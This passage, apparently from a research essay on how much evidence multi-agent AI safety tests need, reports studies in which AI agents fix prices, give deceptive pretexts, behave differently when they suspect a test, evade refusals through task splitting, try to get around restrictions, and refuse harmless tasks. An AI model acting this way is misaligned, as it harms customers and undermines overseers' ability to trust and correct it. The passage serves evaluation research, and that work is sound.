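| Above 10 points for every model and every version of the instructions | It holds for this task and these models |
| Above 10 points for two models and below 10 for the others | It holds only for those two models |
| Above 10 points with the bullet list and below 10 with the sentence | It holds only for the list, and the company has a cheap way to reduce the risk |
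| Below 10 points when the researchers repeat the original set-up | The original claim fails |
| An interval that includes 10 points | Undecided for that condition until there are more runs |

Four models and eight versions of the instructions give 32 intervals, and one or two will probably miss the true value by chance. The researchers should therefore repeat any surprising result before they narrow the claim because of it. They should also be careful about calling the effect stable, because they could easily miss a large change. If the bullet list halved the effect of contact, from 36 points to 18, a comparison with 120 runs per arm in each version would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time.

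They should report the violation rates as well as the effect of contact on them. If one wording led to violations in 90% of runs with or without contact, the claim about interaction would fail for that wording, but the company would have found a more serious problem.

When a developer releases a new version of one of the models, 30 runs per arm are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. If this smaller test finds no clear difference, the problem may be gone, or it may only have shrunk, since 30 runs per arm would usually miss an effect half the original size.

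## What a finding must show before it informs a safety decision

The amount of evidence a finding needs depends on the claim it has to support. A finding that agents built on a model fix prices could be used to support the claim that they did so once, that they do so in most markets, or that a company can stop them by blocking their private messages. Good evidence that they fixed prices once may not help decide whether a safeguard works.

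### Levels of claim

Ye and colleagues distinguish three levels of claim for simulations of human society. An exploratory claim suggests a hypothesis or illustrates something that might happen, and needs only modest evidence that the result isn't an artefact of a single prompt, run or model. A mechanism claim explains why a pattern emerges, so researchers should also vary the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction and how they measure the outcome. A policy claim predicts what an intervention would do, and needs the strongest evidence. Ye and colleagues ask for more evidence at every level when the simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high.

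Their scheme excludes systems built to complete tasks, so it needs some adapting for safety tests. Testers also want to know whether the group affects the behaviour at all and how often the behaviour will occur in real use. Adding these questions gives five levels.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for price fixing |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | One confirmed case | A log in which sellers agree on a price and charge it |
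| It happens more in groups | Agents with and without contact, otherwise alike | Prices are higher when sellers can affect one another |
| This mechanism causes it | An experiment that changes only the proposed cause | Prices fall when researchers remove that cause |
| It will happen at about this rate in deployment | Many runs, or monitoring, under conditions like those of real use | The share of real markets in which agents fix prices |
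| A safeguard prevents it | Trials with and without the safeguard, including ways around it | Prices fall to the competitive level and stay there |

**One run can show that a behavior is possible.** TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price coordination in Vending-Bench Arena, including proposals to set minimum prices or divide up the products. This shows that Opus 5 can try to fix prices. To show that it can succeed, someone would have to check, in at least one run, that the sellers charged the agreed prices, since they often cheated. That result would not have to hold under other prompts, as long as the claim stated the prompt used. Ye and colleagues want even an exploratory result to survive a change of prompt, which is sensible for a hypothesis about people, but this claim is about the agents themselves.

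**The behavior happens more in groups.** A test for price fixing should compare sellers with and without contact. Suppose the agents in the earlier example, whose lamps cost them $10, charge $14 when they can't see one another's prices and $17 when they can exchange messages. Contact then raises the price by $3. The other $4 above cost isn't evidence of collusion, although customers still pay it.

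**A finding must show that the proposed mechanism causes the behavior.** Fish and colleagues have some of the best evidence of this kind on price fixing. They inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into GPT-4 agents' plans, and the agents raised their prices. The equivalent test for Opus 5 would be the training comparison described earlier.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses control runs to test whether an agent's excuse is deceptive. Five agents in a simulated company assign staff to two jobs. Alice and Carol both privately refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to, and their agents may not reveal the reason. In one version, a colleague asks Alice for a meeting at the only time when Bob is free. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting for Alice, used that meeting as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs. In control runs with several models, Alice had no wish to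 avoid Bob. Her agent then moved or declined the colleague's meeting in 58 of 62 runs, and Alice ended up working with Bob in all of them. The wish to avoid Bob therefore caused the refusals, and the meeting was a pretext.

**It will happen at about this rate.** A rate from a test applies to deployment only if the test's mix of conditions matches deployment's. Suppose agents fix prices in 60% of markets where all the sellers run on one model, and in 10% of markets with several models. If half of a tester's markets are of each kind, the overall rate is 35%. If only a tenth of real markets have a single model, the real rate is 15%, even though the tester measured the rate for each kind of market correctly.

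Monitoring agents in real use avoids some of this difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that monitoring the model's use inside the company caught attempts to get around restrictions, or to access services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). The figure excludes attempts the monitors missed. It is also a rate per completion, so a group of agents that produces 10,000 completions a day could average almost one detected attempt a day.

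**A safeguard prevents the behavior.** In Anthropic's pricing experiment, sellers without a private channel still matched prices through a public board, so removing the channel may not be an adequate safeguard. A trial of a safeguard should measure prices. If it only counts messages about prices, a ban on such messages will look like a success even if customers pay as much as before.

Testers also need to look for side effects. When Taraz and colleagues gave agents no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of Alice's and Carol's agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob. A moderate instruction reduced this to 29% and a strict one to 1%, but with either instruction the share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. A test that measured only leaks would have missed this. Telling the agents never to lie made little difference. They made false claims in 28 out of 100 cases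 with that order and 30 out of 100 without it.

A higher level doesn't always require all the lower ones. A company could cap the price of lamps at $12 without knowing why its agents set higher prices, because the cap would work whatever the reason. Knowing the mechanism is more useful for predicting whether a safeguard will still work with a new model or in a different market.

### From a test to real use

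External validity is the extent to which a test result holds in the deployments it is meant to inform. Groups of agents in tests usually differ from deployed groups in several ways, and these differences can make a result either too alarming or too reassuring.

All five agents in each run of *Trilemma* used the same model, while competing companies will often use different ones. Agents in a test also tend to have similar instructions and little history, while deployed agents have different owners, files and memories. Test agents are therefore probably more alike than deployed agents, so they may reach agreements more easily and make the same mistakes as each other more often.

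Tests are also short. In *Trilemma*, the agents had half an hour of simulated time to assign the jobs, and they filled both in only 16 of 70 runs. Often an agent promised that Alice or Carol would explain later, and then the run ended. In a real company, the dispute might have been resolved the next day or become much worse.

Results can also depend on the stakes. In a smaller experiment, Taraz and colleagues changed Alice's reason for avoiding Bob. When the reason was harassment, she never ended up working with him in eight runs. When it was his mannerisms or his accent, she did in six of eight. A tester who had used only a trivial reason might have concluded that agents in such disputes usually give way. The comparison is imperfect because Alice also threatened to quit in some versions, and her friends reacted differently to different reasons. But in one version she threatened to quit over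 Bob's accent, and she still ended up working with him in six of eight runs.

Finally, deployment may involve people who were absent from the test. The employees in *Trilemma* were unavailable, so nobody could release an agent from its instructions or settle the argument. Even changing how another agent asked questions affected the agents' behavior. When the agent chairing the discussion stopped pressing for reasons, the share of agents that made false claims fell from 30% to 13%, but the share that misled others using only true statements rose from 41% to 52%. If a human manager asked fewer questions, agents might similarly lie less without being more honest.

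Results can differ greatly even between similar tests. GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main version of *Trilemma*, but in the test that offered a ready-made excuse, they used it in 8 of 10 runs. That test's stricter confidentiality instruction may explain part of the difference. Taraz and colleagues don't claim that their rates apply elsewhere, which seems right. To support a broader claim, they would need to vary the mixture of models, the length of the run and the other features above, and see which change the result.

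### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks nobody will get hurt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Agents can also mistake a real situation for a test. Taraz and colleagues point out that in AISI's security tests, agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation while acting on real people.

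There is now some evidence on whether agents in groups recognize that they are being tested. Taraz and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 350 agents in 70 runs of *Trilemma*, using seven models that anyone can download. Ninety agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. One wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly."

A language model picked out 3,768 sentences that might show awareness of a test, but a second check kept only 38% of them. Many of the rejected sentences accurately described the agents' situation, such as remarks that their colleagues were AI assistants. Without the second check, a tester would have exaggerated how often the agents showed awareness of a test.

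The 26% also averages very different models. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents that suspected a test. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 37 of 50 agents did, so at least eight of its ten groups included such an agent. With Kimi K3, only 1 of 50 did. Role seemed to matter as well, since the agent that chaired the discussion suspected a test in 26 of 70 runs and the manager's agent in 11. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests measuring recognition separately for each persona, because a character designed to be wary was the most vocal about being tested. However, its evidence comes from questioning each character alone and asking each question only once.

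It is less clear whether recognizing the test changed what the agents did. Among Alice's and Carol's agents, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test deceived others (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Most of this gap arose because the DeepSeek models deceived often whether or not they suspected anything. Taraz and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Even if we treat the agents as independent, which they aren't, the 95% confidence interval for the raw gap runs from about −6 to 23 percentage points.

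This comparison also can't show how one agent's suspicion affects the rest of the group. If an agent tells the others that they are in a test, they may all change their behaviour. To measure this, researchers could give one randomly chosen agent in some groups a clue, such as a folder named "evaluation scenario 7", and compare the other four agents with those in groups that had no clue. The same experiment would work for sellers. If they formed more cartels without the clue, earlier tests had probably underestimated the problem.

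### What developers and official bodies test

Developers publish system cards to describe new models' abilities and safety. In late August 2026, Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent evaluations in these cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests of Opus 5.

In those capability tests, Anthropic compared teams with single agents on two benchmarks. In one, agents find obscure facts on the web, and in the other, they rebuild a program without seeing its source code. On the web benchmark, a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points higher than the best single agent. The team was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, though it cost more. On the other benchmark, a team of five reached a middling score in less than half the time a single agent took. These results are useful for judging what a team can do, but they don't show whether it is more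 likely than a single agent to do something harmful.

Anthropic could turn its two multi-agent set-ups into a safety test with fairly little work. In one, every agent sees the whole task. In the other, a lead agent writes instructions for helpers, who never see the original task. Ding and colleagues found that dividing tasks this way led Claude to carry out harmful work it would otherwise have refused. Anthropic already tests single agents on harmful tasks, so it could give the same tasks to both kinds of team and compare the refusal rates. A difference might have causes other than the division of tasks, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

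A related gap concerns failures that many copies of a model share. According to Anderson, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may become misaligned only in certain contexts. He finds its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable but thinks it underestimates the chance of very widespread failures in critical work. Evidence that a model has no consistent hidden goal doesn't establish how likely such failures are. Counting how many copies fail on the same input, as in the earlier test for shared mistakes, would be more informative.

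#### An official exercise

Government bodies have also started to run joint tests of agents, though not of groups of agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Two models did the tasks in each language, each working alone with simulated tools. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and they are open about the problems they found.

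On average, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, refusing a harmless request, or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agents couldn't carry them out. A safety score that combines danger with incompetence is hard to use in a decision, since the two problems need different solutions.

The results come from one run per combination of language and model. With one attempt per task, a tester can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same half of the tasks from one that fails every task half the time. The difference matters for security because an attacker who can keep trying would eventually get the second agent to fail every task. South Korea's team ran five repetitions per setting in a side experiment, so repetition was feasible on a smaller scale.

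The LLM judges also disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Errors that large could easily hide a 10-point difference between separate and interacting agents. Some agents noticed they were in a simulation. One invented a false identity for a Social Security application, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It isn't clear whether it would have invented one for a real application.

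A future exercise could use fewer languages and use the resources saved for repeated runs, with and without a second agent. This would show less about translation but much more about groups of agents.

### One confirmed case and many clean runs

Suppose a tester finds one log in which two agents agree on a price and charge it. The agents sometimes fix prices in that set-up, but the rate could be 1 in 10 runs or 1 in 100,000. The rate is especially uncertain if the tester searched through thousands of runs for the most alarming one.

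The company can still act on the log, but it should first check that the log is accurate and that no person told the agents to collude. If the agents made their agreement in the comments of a shared spreadsheet, the company can stop them from writing comments there. To do that, it only needs to know that the agents have found a way to communicate that it didn't intend, not how often this happens.

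OpenAI missed such an opportunity before the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson notes that OpenAI erased the agents' June message board without detecting it. If someone had noticed the board, that one case would have been reason enough to stop agents from leaving messages in the software store, even without proof that contact made the agents more dangerous.

A test that finds no failures is harder to use. As explained earlier, 299 runs without a cartel can rule out a rate above 1%. But a company with 1,000 similar markets could still have ten cartels at that rate. If the scoring catches only 60% of cartels, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.7%.

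When a test finds no collusion, that result applies only to the kind of group tested. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a group can include the same model more than once, even before anyone varies the agents' roles or instructions. The agents might also need more time to form a cartel than the test allowed, or they might have recognised the test and behaved well.

Sometimes agents are safe only because they are incompetent. The GPT-5-mini consultants in the study by Shen and colleagues kept failing to send emails. Sellers with that problem would struggle to form a cartel, but a better model might succeed. Seah and colleagues report that frequent technical failures made it difficult to judge how safe agents would be as they improve.

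A test that finds no problem is more convincing if testers check that it could have found one. For example, suppose the scoring detects a scripted cartel, and the real agents can collude when ordered to but never do so unprompted in 299 runs. This is good evidence that the agents have little inclination to collude in that set-up.

### How much validation to demand

Demanding strong evidence at every level before anyone acts would cause long delays. If validating a finding takes six months, the agents will have done their damage by then, and the company may have replaced them. Some damage, such as the theft of private data, is irreversible.

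Another objection to high standards is their cost. Ye and colleagues accept that small laboratories can't audit everything, but reply that exploratory claims need less checking and that researchers can disclose what they left out. This is a good answer for researchers with limited budgets, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide quickly, because a claim that an intervention will work still needs the strongest evidence.

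Acting on weak findings can make things worse. A company that reads about agents corrupting one another might block all messages between its own agents. In some of Zhu's tasks, this would have blocked messages that prevented violations. Weak findings can also make people doubt later ones. A regulator who had responded to the misleading Moltbook screenshots might be slower to believe a report like the one on Hugging Face.

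Much of this disagreement goes away if the evidence required depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a cartel would cost customers $500,000, and closing the agents' private channel would cost $2,000. Closing the channel is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing the cartel, and one confirmed case may be enough evidence of that. Banning agents from setting prices might cost $300,000, so it would need more than a 60% chance, which a single log can't establish. The company could close the channel now, collect better evidence about the ban, and reopen the channel if closing it proves useless.

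This approach works less well for catastrophic harms. The $300,000 ban would be worthwhile against a possible loss of $500 million even if the probability of that loss were only 0.06%. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 5,000 runs without a case, and those runs would cover only the groups that testers thought to assemble. People who disagree about such a risk may still disagree after testing, because the decision depends on probabilities too small for the tests to measure.
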